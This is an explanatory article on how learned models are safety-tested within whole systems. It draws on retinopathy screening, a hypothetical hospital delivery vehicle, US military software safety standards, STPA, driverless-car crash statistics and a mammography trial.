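# Safety-specific and generic testing of learned models in their system context

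## What is tested, and why safety belongs to the whole system

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers usually test such a model on examples kept out of training and count how often its output is right. Safety engineering considers the whole system in which the model works, such as a vehicle, clinic or aircraft, and how that system could hurt someone. A model that is usually right in the developers' tests can still contribute to harm once it is working alongside sensors, motors and people.

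Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, is a well-documented case of an accurate model used in a difficult setting. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and waited up to 10 weeks for a reading. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the model identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result in less than 10 minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used it in 11 Thai clinics.

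Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) reports that the system rejected 21% of the images, although human readers found them acceptable. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* gives an upload time of 60 to 90 seconds per image, and one nurse reported screening only 10 patients in the first two hours of a morning. Accuracy on stored images does not depend on a clinic's lighting or internet connection, so improving it would not have exposed either problem.

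Part of the remedy was a change outside the model. Beede (2020) explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team stopped automatically referring every patient whose image was rejected. Instead, eye specialists reviewed the image alongside the patient's records, which spared some people an unnecessary trip and a missed day of work.

The system has since performed well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with specialists re-reading every image as a safety mechanism. The system caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. In India, where the system had screened about 600,000 patients, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked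 a random sample of 4,537. The system recognised 97.0% of severe cases among the images it could grade. It still rejected 20.9% of images, compared with 13.1% for human graders, partly because the developers had set the quality threshold to favour accurate diagnosis on the images that passed. A stricter threshold can therefore raise the accuracy figure while also causing more patients to make extra journeys. By March 2026, Google and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia had provided more than one million screenings, according to *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026).

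### The vocabulary, applied to one small vehicle

Safety engineers have established terms for all this, which are easiest to follow using one machine as an example. A hypothetical uncrewed vehicle weighs 150 kilograms and carries supplies around a hospital campus at walking pace. A camera feeds an object detector, a learned model that marks any people in each picture. A planning program stops the vehicle when the detector marks a person in its path. As a backup, an ultrasonic sensor on the front bumper applies the brakes whenever it detects an obstacle within two metres.

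A mishap is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment, such as a vehicle hitting a person. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to a mishap. For example, the vehicle is moving towards a person and is not slowing down. The hazard may pass without harm if the person steps aside. A causal factor is a mechanism that can bring the hazard about. Testing the detector could reveal that it misses people, but not other causal factors, such as worn brakes, a planner that reacts too late, or a backup that a technician left switched off after a repair.

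A mitigation is a design feature, safeguard or procedure meant to remove a hazard or reduce its risk, such as the ultrasonic backup, a lower top speed or a daily lens cleaning. Acceptable risk is the combination of severity and probability of harm that the responsible authority is willing to accept. It concerns harm to people, and engineers usually express it per hour or per journey. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) gives one death in 100 million hours as an example for a truck on a freeway. Residual risk is what remains after the mitigations are in place and verified. If it is above the acceptable level, the vehicle needs more mitigation or should not be driven.

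All of this holds only under stated conditions. The operating domain is the set of places, weather, speeds and users the designers built the system for. Here that means paved paths, daylight and dusk, no snow, and pedestrians who may be ill or unsteady. The system context consists of the hardware, other software, people and physical surroundings with which the model operates.

Christian Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety* argues that software by itself cannot be unsafe, and neither can a learned model. The danger arises when the output moves something, or when a person acts on it. A detector that overlooks a patient on the ground harms nobody if it is only running on an office laptop. The chapter uses safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a pressure tank full of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure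 is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve makes even a thin-walled tank safer. Kästner compares model accuracy and robustness (stable output under small changes of input) to the thicker walls. They are worth having, but they don't address what happens when the model is still wrong.

### The same detector, tested in two ways

Generic testing measures how well a model or system performs its function over a broad sample, without starting from particular hazards. For the detector, the developers would set aside several thousand labelled photographs, run the model on them and report the share of people it found. They could split the result by weather or time of day, or drive the whole vehicle around the campus for a month and count its errors. The testing would still be generic, because no particular hazard determined what went into the sample.

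Safety-specific testing, a term from US military software safety rules, means deriving tests from identified hazards and their causes to show that the safeguards against them work. The tester starts with a hazard, here the vehicle moving towards a person without slowing, and lists what could cause it. Some causes are likely to occur together, such as a fallen patient lying on the path, fading light and mud on the lens. So the tester lays a dummy on the path at dusk, smears the lens and sends the vehicle towards the dummy at full speed. The vehicle passes if it stops before reaching the dummy. The position of the box drawn by the detector helps explain the result but does not decide it.

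Another run assumes the detector has failed. The tester blocks all its output and checks that the ultrasonic backup stops the vehicle without it. No detector score, however high, can replace this run, because the detector takes no part in it. Kästner's *Safety* similarly recommends deliberately injecting wrong predictions, because a learned model will eventually make mistakes and the system has to stay safe when it does.

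The limits of the operating domain need their own tests. If the designers excluded fog from the domain, the system has to detect fog and stop the vehicle. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that this detection often relies on another learned component, which also makes errors.

### Why an error rate is not a risk

The detector's error rate is the number of wrong outputs per image. Risk combines the severity of harm with its probability over a period of use. Converting the error rate into risk requires information that the test set does not contain.

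Errors differ in how much harm they cause. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a person, the vehicle loses a few seconds, but if it mistakes a person for a shadow, the vehicle may hit someone. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) criticises standard held-out testing for weighting such errors equally, and notes that a model with 99% accuracy may have severe weaknesses hidden in the remaining 1%. It also objects that the usual score ignores the context of an error, so a missed stop sign counts the same whether or not a cyclist is crossing.

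Exposure, or how often the system encounters situations where an error is dangerous, also matters. A collection of street photographs will contain few people lying on the ground, but a hospital campus may well have more. The National Academies explain that statistical learning achieves a low overall error rate partly through worse performance on rare cases in exchange for better performance on common ones. The error rate therefore rises when the rare cases become more common, as when a hospital adopts an imaging model trained on a different mix of patients.

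Risk also depends on how errors cluster in time. Suppose the detector misses a person in 1% of frames, and the vehicle can still stop in time if the detector finds the person in any one of five successive frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the person in all five would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if something such as mud on the lens hides the person in all five frames whenever it hides them in one, the probability is 1%. That is 100 million times higher, with the same per-frame error rate.

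Finally, the rest of the system can compensate for an error or make it worse. Both happened in the retinopathy programme. Brant and colleagues report that the model graded four severe cases in the Indian sample as moderate, but all four patients still reached an ophthalmologist because the clinics referred everyone with a moderate grade or above. However, 3.7% of cases of sight-threatening disease, a wider category that includes swelling at the centre of the retina, were not referred. In Thailand, the original procedure made matters worse, because a blurred photograph meant a day's travel for the patient.

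### Two detectors: an invented example

Suppose the campus fleet has 10,000 encounters a year with a person in a vehicle's path. In 9,800 the person is standing in daylight, and in 200 the person is lying down at dusk. The operator can buy detector A or detector B. The ultrasonic backup, mounted at knee height, stops the vehicle for 99% of the standing people the detector misses, but for only 20% of those lying down, because most of its beam passes over them. Hitting a standing person causes bruises and scores 1 for harm, while running over a person lying down scores 10.

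| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Standing people missed, of 9,800 | 49 (0.5%) | 196 (2%) |
| Lying people missed, of 200 | 60 (30%) | 10 (5%) |
| Share of all people detected | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Standing people struck, after the backup | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| Lying people struck, after the backup | 48 | 8 |
| Total harm score per year | 480 | 82 |

Detector A makes about half as many errors as detector B but causes almost six times the harm. Either the backup or the difference in severity is enough to reverse the ranking by error count. With no backup, the difference in severity would give A a score of 649 and B a score of 296. With the backup but with all injuries weighted equally, about 48 people would be struck with A and about 10 with B.

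The ranking also depends on the operating domain. On the same assumptions, A becomes the safer purchase if fewer than about one encounter in 13,000 involves someone lying down, which might be true inside a staffed warehouse. The operator could also do better by lowering the ultrasonic sensor than by switching detectors. If the lowered sensor also stops the vehicle for 99% of people lying down, the score with detector A falls from 480 to about 6.5, well below B's score with the sensor at knee height. Comparing the two detectors alone could not have revealed that option. The arithmetic assumes that the backup fails independently of the detector within each type of encounter. A splash of mud that covers both would break that assumption and should be tested for.

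### What each kind of testing can find

Safety-specific testing depends on a list of hazards, and the list will have gaps. *Safety* acknowledges that no method of hazard analysis is guaranteed to identify every hazard and cause. Dietterich describes engineered systems as robust to the hazards their designers knew about and vulnerable to new ones. Generic testing on a broad sample can expose failures that nobody listed. If the campus detector fails on people under umbrellas, a month of ordinary driving in the rain may reveal the failure, while a test plan that omits umbrellas will not. The Thai fieldwork was closer to this kind of discovery than to a check of listed safeguards. Generic testing also shows how often failures occur, which any estimate of risk needs, and quickly shows developers when a new version of the model is worse.

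Its weakness is that dangerous combinations are rare and safeguards are seldom needed. A month of driving may include no fallen patient at dusk and no occasion to use the backup, so a disconnected backup would go unnoticed. Encountering enough of these events by chance can take an impractical amount of driving. A tester can stage one in an afternoon with a dummy and a muddy lens, but that test reveals little about how often the event will happen in use.

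A safety-specific test can also have the wrong pass criterion. Dietterich gives the example of a car that must keep two metres away from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way and the car records a gap of more than two metres, the car has met the requirement. A track test would catch this fault because a dummy does not jump, but anyone checking a log of gaps from public roads would miss it unless they worked out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

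Some regulators already require more than one kind of evidence. According to *Safety*, the US Food and Drug Administration wants manufacturers of new medical devices that use machine learning to provide an offline evaluation of the model, a clinical trial of the whole product, and proof that they followed current engineering practice, including analysing hazards and building in mitigations.

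## US military software safety rules: from a hazard to a test

The US Department of Defense requires safety-specific testing for nearly all software that could contribute to an accident with a military system. The rule comes from the department's standard *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard's 49 mandatory definitions do not include "safety-specific testing". Most of the practical detail is in a companion guide, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), which sets out the steps from a hazard to a finished test. The procedure assumes that somebody has written down what the software should do, so parts of it are poorly suited to learned models.

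### How the standard grades software

For a system as a whole, the standard combines the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. Severity has four levels. A catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal one could make someone miss working days, and a negligible one would cause less harm than that. Probability ranges from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix assigns each combination a high, serious, medium or low risk.

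Software does not fit this scheme. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of similar pumps, but most programs are written for one application and have no such history. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware, in five categories:

- Autonomous software controls the hardware, and nothing else can detect trouble and step in.
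- Semi-autonomous software also controls the hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. The category includes displays that an operator must act on immediately.
- Redundant fault-tolerant software needs a person or another device to complete its commands, and several independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition.
- Influential software gives operators safety information, but they can avoid a mishap without acting on it.
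- The last category has no effect on safety.

Each piece of software gets a grade from 1, the most demanding, to 5, based on its degree of control and the severity of the possible mishap. Autonomous software gets grade 1 if the mishap could be catastrophic or critical, and grade 3 if it could be marginal. Semi-autonomous software gets grade 1 for a catastrophic mishap, grade 2 for a critical one and grade 3 for a marginal one. Redundant software gets grade 2 for a catastrophic mishap and grade 3 for a critical one. Influential software gets grade 3 if it could contribute to a catastrophic mishap. All other software with some bearing on safety gets grade 4, and software with none gets grade 5.

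Grades 1 to 4 require safety-specific testing, and grades 1 to 3 require it "in-depth". Grade 3 also requires an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture (how its parts fit together). Grade 2 extends that analysis to the detailed design, and grade 1 extends it to the code as well. A program manager who leaves out the required work must record the software's contribution to risk as high for grade 1, serious for grade 2, medium for grade 3 or low for grade 4. The manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal case for accepting that risk.

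A grade therefore sets how much evidence the developers must provide, and grade 1 software may turn out to be very safe. Good architecture can reduce the evidence required. For example, adding an independent safeguard to autonomous software with critical consequences moves it from grade 1 to grade 2 and removes the requirement for code analysis. If the software could kill someone, one safeguard is not enough to move it out of grade 1.

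### From the hazard record to the test report

Under the guide, safety engineers start by listing the system's potential hazards and entering each one in a tracking database, where it stays for the life of the system. They then work out what would happen if each of the system's functions were unavailable, malfunctioned, ran out of sequence or ran at the wrong time. The worst consequence determines the severity used in the grade.

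Next, engineers look for the hazard's causes in the hardware, the software and the people. A fault tree, a diagram of how causes combine, shows which causes are dangerous alone and which are dangerous only together. When they assign probabilities to the causes, the guide recommends setting the probability of software failure to one, which shows how far the design depends on the software.

The campus vehicle shows why that is useful for learned models. If the detector in the invented fleet always fails, the vehicles run over 160 of the 200 people a year who lie in their path, because the knee-high ultrasonic sensor misses most of them. Lowering the sensor, as in the earlier example, reduces that to two. Engineers can therefore find the badly placed sensor without knowing how accurate the detector is.

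Engineers derive mitigation requirements from the hazard's causes. The standard ranks the options: eliminate the hazard by choosing another design, alter the design to reduce the risk, add safety devices, add warnings, and finally use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programs should avoid relying on the last group alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. Engineers also have to make broad requirements specific. A tester can't do much with "Start up in a known safe state" until the engineers have worked out which states are unsafe and which start-up steps could lead to them.

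Testers then write test cases for the safety requirements. According to the guide, the tests should show that the software:

- performs each safety function as intended, on time and in the right order;
- performs no undocumented or unintended functions;
- behaves as expected in nominal (normal) and off-nominal (abnormal) conditions;
- detects faults, isolates them so that they do not spread, and announces them to whoever must respond;
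- recovers by itself where the requirements call for it.

For grades 1 and 2, the off-nominal tests include out-of-range inputs, corrupted messages, timing errors, forbidden mode changes, and startup with a fault already present. Testers must also check any simulations against real hardware and data.

Finally, the engineers trace each result back through the requirement to the hazard record. If the developers have postponed or only partly met a requirement, some risk remains. Its size depends on the severity of the mishap, the other mitigations and how they combine, and whether the system can detect the failure and recover. The responsible authority must accept the residual risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a user representative must agree if the risk is serious or high. Later changes to the software go through the same analysis and testing.

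### STPA: accidents in which nothing breaks

A fault tree shows how failures combine, but some accidents happen even though every part does what its designers intended. Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers these accidents by treating safety as a control problem. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes how the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command uses STPA alongside MIL-STD-882E.

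The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback they receive. For each command they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, is given when it should not be, comes too early, too late or out of order, lasts too long, or stops too soon.

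The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take the unsafe action or why the system might fail to carry out a correct command. A loss scenario is close to a test case because it specifies the circumstances to set up and the behaviour to look for. For the campus vehicle's command to brake, the analysis might produce the following.

| Unsafe braking | Loss scenario | Test |
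|---|---|---|
| Never starts | The detector misses a person lying on the path at dusk, and the ultrasonic beam passes overhead | Lay a dummy on the path and block the detector's output |
| Starts without need | The detector takes a shadow for a person, and the vehicle stops dead in front of a cyclist behind it | Cast a shadow on the path and measure how sharply the vehicle slows |
| Starts too late | The planner waits for several pictures to agree before it brakes | Move a dummy into the path and time the delay |
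| Stops too soon | The vehicle halts so close that the person is below the camera's view, and the planner treats the path as clear | Leave the dummy in front of the halted vehicle for ten minutes |

In the last row, nothing has failed. The detector correctly reports that the picture contains no person, and the planner follows its instructions. The problem arises from where the vehicle has just stopped, so a larger set of test photographs would not reveal it.

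Mutuel reports that applying STPA to the Army's future helicopter programme revealed missing interfaces between systems and produced test cases that spanned several disciplines, but gives no counts. The quality of the result depends heavily on involving the right people, including operators and maintainers. Mutuel considers the method helpful but "not a complete solution" for AI systems whose use is flexible or uncertain. Researchers have since tried STPA on general-purpose AI models.

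### One hazard, followed to a verdict

One hazard of the campus vehicle illustrates the whole procedure: the vehicle is moving towards a person lying on the path and is not slowing down. It is heavy enough to kill a frail patient, so the severity is catastrophic. The ultrasonic sensor is an independent safeguard for standing people, which makes the detector and planner semi-autonomous in that case, but it mostly does not work for people lying down, so "autonomous" is the more accurate category here. Both categories lead to grade 1 because someone could die.

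The engineers examine one cause, the combination of dusk, a muddy lens and an ultrasonic beam that passes over the person. They lower the ultrasonic sensor and write a requirement that, when the detector gives no output, the vehicle must stop at least half a metre short of a person lying on the path.

The engineers can now work out what the brakes have to do. If the vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second and the sensor responds at two metres, that leaves 1.5 metres in which to stop. If the brakes slow the vehicle by 1.5 metres per second every second on wet paving, the braking distance is 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5), or 0.75 metres. The vehicle covers the other 0.75 metres in half a second, so the engineers add a second requirement that the brakes engage within half a second of the first echo. A technician can check this in a workshop.

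For the main test, the testers wet the path at dusk, load the vehicle fully and smear mud over the lens and the ultrasonic sensor. They block the detector's output, lay a dummy across the path and send the vehicle towards it at full speed. They do this 60 times with the dummy in different positions. The vehicle passes if, in every run, it stops at least half a metre from the dummy and reports the detector fault to its operator. The testers also run the vehicle in dry daylight with everything working to cover the nominal case.

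Suppose the backup passes all 60 runs. The testers enter the result in the hazard record, next to the cause and the requirement, and the engineers then have to assess the remaining risk. If the runs are independent and representative, 60 successes give 95% confidence that the backup fails less than about 5% of the time in these conditions. Detector A from the earlier example misses 60 people lying down each year, so the test cannot rule out that the fleet will run over about three of them a year. The standard's matrix rates that as a high risk for a mishap that could kill.

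The safeguard passed its test, but the evidence is still too weak to call the risk low. About 300 runs without a failure would lower the bound from 5% to 1%, or 0.6 people a year. The engineers could also halve the vehicle's speed at dusk, which would cut the braking distance to about 19 centimetres and make any collision less severe. They would then repeat the test at the new speed.

### Where a learned model does not fit

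The 60 runs test the backup. The engineers first run into difficulties when they try to apply the same procedure to the detector, as grade 1 requires.

The first obstacle is the specification. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities consider unclear, incorrect or missing requirements the main cause of software defects. The detector's specification is largely implicit in its training data, which consists of photographs with boxes that labellers drew around people. Nobody wrote a rule for a patient under a blanket with one foot showing, so the labellers decided such cases picture by picture, perhaps inconsistently. Engineers can still write the requirement "detect a person lying down at dusk" and test for it, but they cannot trace it to the part of the program that fulfils it, because no such part exists.

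Code review has a similar problem. For grade 1 software, reviewers check that the logic and timing are correct and that the program contains no unused code or unintended functions. In the detector they would find a fairly short program that multiplies and adds numbers correctly. But its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights set during training, and a reviewer can learn very little from reading them about which people the detector will miss. The guide also requires tests that exercise the program's statements and, for grade 1, the conditions behind its decisions. A test with a single photograph would cover nearly every statement in a typical image-recognition network. Code review is still worth doing for the planner and for the code that feeds pictures to the detector, where an ordinary bug could deliver an old frame or swap the colours.

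Retraining a model can also require more retesting than changing conventional software. The guide requires developers to retest every safety function they have updated, along with any software that is not partitioned from it. With conventional software, they can often confine a change to one partitioned module. But retraining the detector on more pictures of people lying down may change all its weights, which could affect its performance on people standing up. In practice, developers have to repeat all the detector's tests after every retraining.

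*System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* (Devoid and Middendorf, 2024) argues that the usual combination of severity and probability does not work for learned components, because the probability of a misclassification is hard to determine. The paper allows that a measured success rate can sometimes serve as a probability, but warns that a slight change in the operating domain can alter that rate a great deal. Developers can run a learned model on thousands of examples and count its errors, which in one respect makes it easier to deal with than conventional software, but the count is valid only for conditions like those in the sample. For example, a detector tested on a summer campus has no known error rate for November, when people wear dark coats and dusk comes before the afternoon visitors leave.

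Some AI systems are nondeterministic, meaning that they can give different results for the same input, and Devoid and Middendorf attribute much of the problem to this. But the problem remains even with the many trained detectors that always give the same answer for the same picture, because nobody can say in advance which new pictures they will get wrong.

The team can tolerate considerable uncertainty about the detector if an independent safeguard prevents the mishap reliably enough with the detector switched off. But if only the learned model can recognise the danger, the team has to find evidence about the model itself.

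### Analysing the data and the operating domain

Devoid and Middendorf, of the safety engineering firm A-P-T Research, propose four analyses to fill the gap. The first examines how the model's output affects the safety functions of the larger system. The second defines the operating domain and checks that something keeps the system within it. The third traces where the training and test data came from and checks whether they are good enough, plentiful enough and representative of that domain. The fourth probes the model, including its response to hazardous inputs. Developers can then reduce the risk by improving the data or adding guardrails, usually ordinary software that blocks outputs outside set limits.

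This at least gives engineers the missing specification in a form they can inspect. For the campus vehicle, they would compare the training photographs with the list of causes and might find only a handful of people lying down, all in daylight. The proposal is less helpful for deciding when the data are good enough. It gives no thresholds, and the paper describes the firm's own process but reports no results from a system that went through it.

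*Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert, Journal of System Safety, 2023) proposes a "data hazard analysis", a qualitative review of a training set intended to reduce the risk that bad data will produce a bad model. AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe, likewise treats the data as needing its own safety requirements.

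Mutuel's safety concerns cover the model's whole life, from identifying hazards in the data to monitoring the system in use. They include keeping a model's training and testing independent, and limiting how much developers may prune a model (remove parts to make it smaller). The Army office has also begun to revise its software safety regulation for AI, including the rules for setting grades and assessing defects.

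### STPA for a drone that learned to fly

Some learned models choose actions directly. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns which ones earn a high score. The result is a control policy that turns sensor readings into commands. Because one network handles seeing, planning and steering, analysts cannot draw the separate boxes for them that STPA normally requires.

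Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *RL-STPA*, with funding from the US Army. Analysts divide the mission into phases instead of diagramming the controller. They identify unsafe actions in each phase, then test the trained policy in that phase alone while varying the conditions. They use the failures they find to limit where the system may operate or to change its training.

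The team tried this on a simulated drone delivering packages in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. After 20 million training steps, they tested how well it flew around a single tree in different winds, and counted a flight as successful if the drone reached the other side.

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
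| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

A cluster of three trees reduced the success rate to 90% even in still air. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most of the failures to steering that was too weak or too strong.

In still air, the drone reached its target on all 20 flights but came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre limit allowed. The success rate did not reflect this violation, which the researchers found only because they had named "violates minimum separation" as a hazard and measured the distance.

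The wind tests are partly generic. The researchers tried a range of speeds and saw where performance collapsed, so they did not have to guess in advance that 9 metres per second would be a problem. Their full method also includes sensor noise, slow motors and fog, but in the reported experiments they varied only the wind and the trees.

The evidence does not support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles that do not vary in size. The drone broke its separation rule in still air, and the samples are small. If the 95% figure also comes from 20 flights, it represents one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 20%. The team added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report how the retrained drone performed. They acknowledge that the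 method may miss rare cases and that a real drone may fail in ways the simulator does not reproduce.

### The revision of the standard

Since 2021, a Pentagon working group has been considering whether to recommend revising MIL-STD-882E, cancelling it in favour of a non-government standard, or replacing parts of it. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that the group's technical team had found 62 gaps in revision E. An amendment, Change 1, had come out in September 2023 to address harm to civilians. If the group recommended keeping the standard and the Defense Standardization Council agreed, the Air Force would prepare revision F in increments. Mutuel's slides list AI and machine learning among the subjects planned for revision F.

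Revision F does not appear to have been published yet. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still uses revision E with Change 1 in a safety supplement dated 1 May for one of its test centres. For now, military programmes that use learned models have to fit them into grades designed around conventional software and decide for themselves what counts as enough evidence about the data.

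## Crash records and a clinical trial: what counting outcomes can show

Developers can run the whole system for a long time and count how many people it harms, instead of analysing the learned model and its data. This is the strongest form of generic testing. It needs no specification or list of hazards, and the result already reflects the sensors, the users, the weather and every safeguard. But the rarer the harm, the longer the count has to run.

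### The bound when nothing has gone wrong

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials, each with the same probability p of failure. The probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record does not prove that p is zero, but it makes large values of p implausible. The usual convention is to reject any value that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

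(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With n = 60, this gives the 5% limit, at 95% confidence, on failures of the campus vehicle's backup. The same formula works for miles or hours if failures occur independently at a constant rate. If testing produces one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and with two failures it becomes 6.3.

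Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the rate of fatal accidents on US roads at a little over 10 per billion miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that its rate is no higher than 10 per billion, and 3 billion miles to show that it is no higher than one per billion.

Showing safety by counting failures is even harder in aviation, where regulators expect that no aircraft of a given type will suffer a catastrophic failure condition in the type's whole operational life. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into about one failure per billion flight hours. The bound then requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. Their own estimate for the same fleet is 115 years because they use a weaker standard. They rely on the result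 that a system that has run for n hours without failing has roughly an even chance of running for another n, if nothing else is known about it.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that running several independently written versions of a program does not solve the problem, because nobody can show by testing that the versions fail independently. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the bound to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its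 rate was no higher. That would take 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

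| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, so the remaining doubt is about the human benchmark. Waymo builds this benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, but does not adjust for the time of day. For the any-injury comparison, it also raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

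The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than human drivers' (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

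The two studies agree closely on injuries overall but use very different human baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes. They also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes, so both studies still find a large reduction in the city, 90% in one and 76% in the other. Combining Waymo's crash rate from one study with the human rate from the other would badly distort the result.

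Some of the reduction in injuries has little to do with driving skill. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which left fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection by also comparing Waymo with recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models. Both groups still included drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures show an improvement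 on current driving, which is a lower standard than sober, attentive driving.

It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in their 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 over that distance, and would have had none about a third of the time. At the same rate, human drivers would be involved in about six over 271 million miles. Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or death include any fatal ones, so between zero and three were fatal, unless outstanding police reports add to the count. Zero would be strong evidence of an improvement over human drivers, but three would be weak evidence, since human drivers would have three or fewer about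 15% of the time.

The public may also expect driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold reduction in road deaths would be "nowhere near good enough" for driverless cars. They consider a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, demonstrating a hundredfold improvement on 10 fatal accidents per billion miles would take over 140 years without a fatal accident.

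### A screening trial with enough cases to count

Counting is much easier when the outcome is common and researchers can assign people to each system at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening that met both conditions. Random assignment also removes the main difficulty with Waymo's record, because the comparison group is made up of similar women screened in the same programme over the same period.

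Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes how the AI sorted examinations for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect cancers. The trial therefore tested how radiologists performed with the AI, rather than the model's accuracy on stored images.

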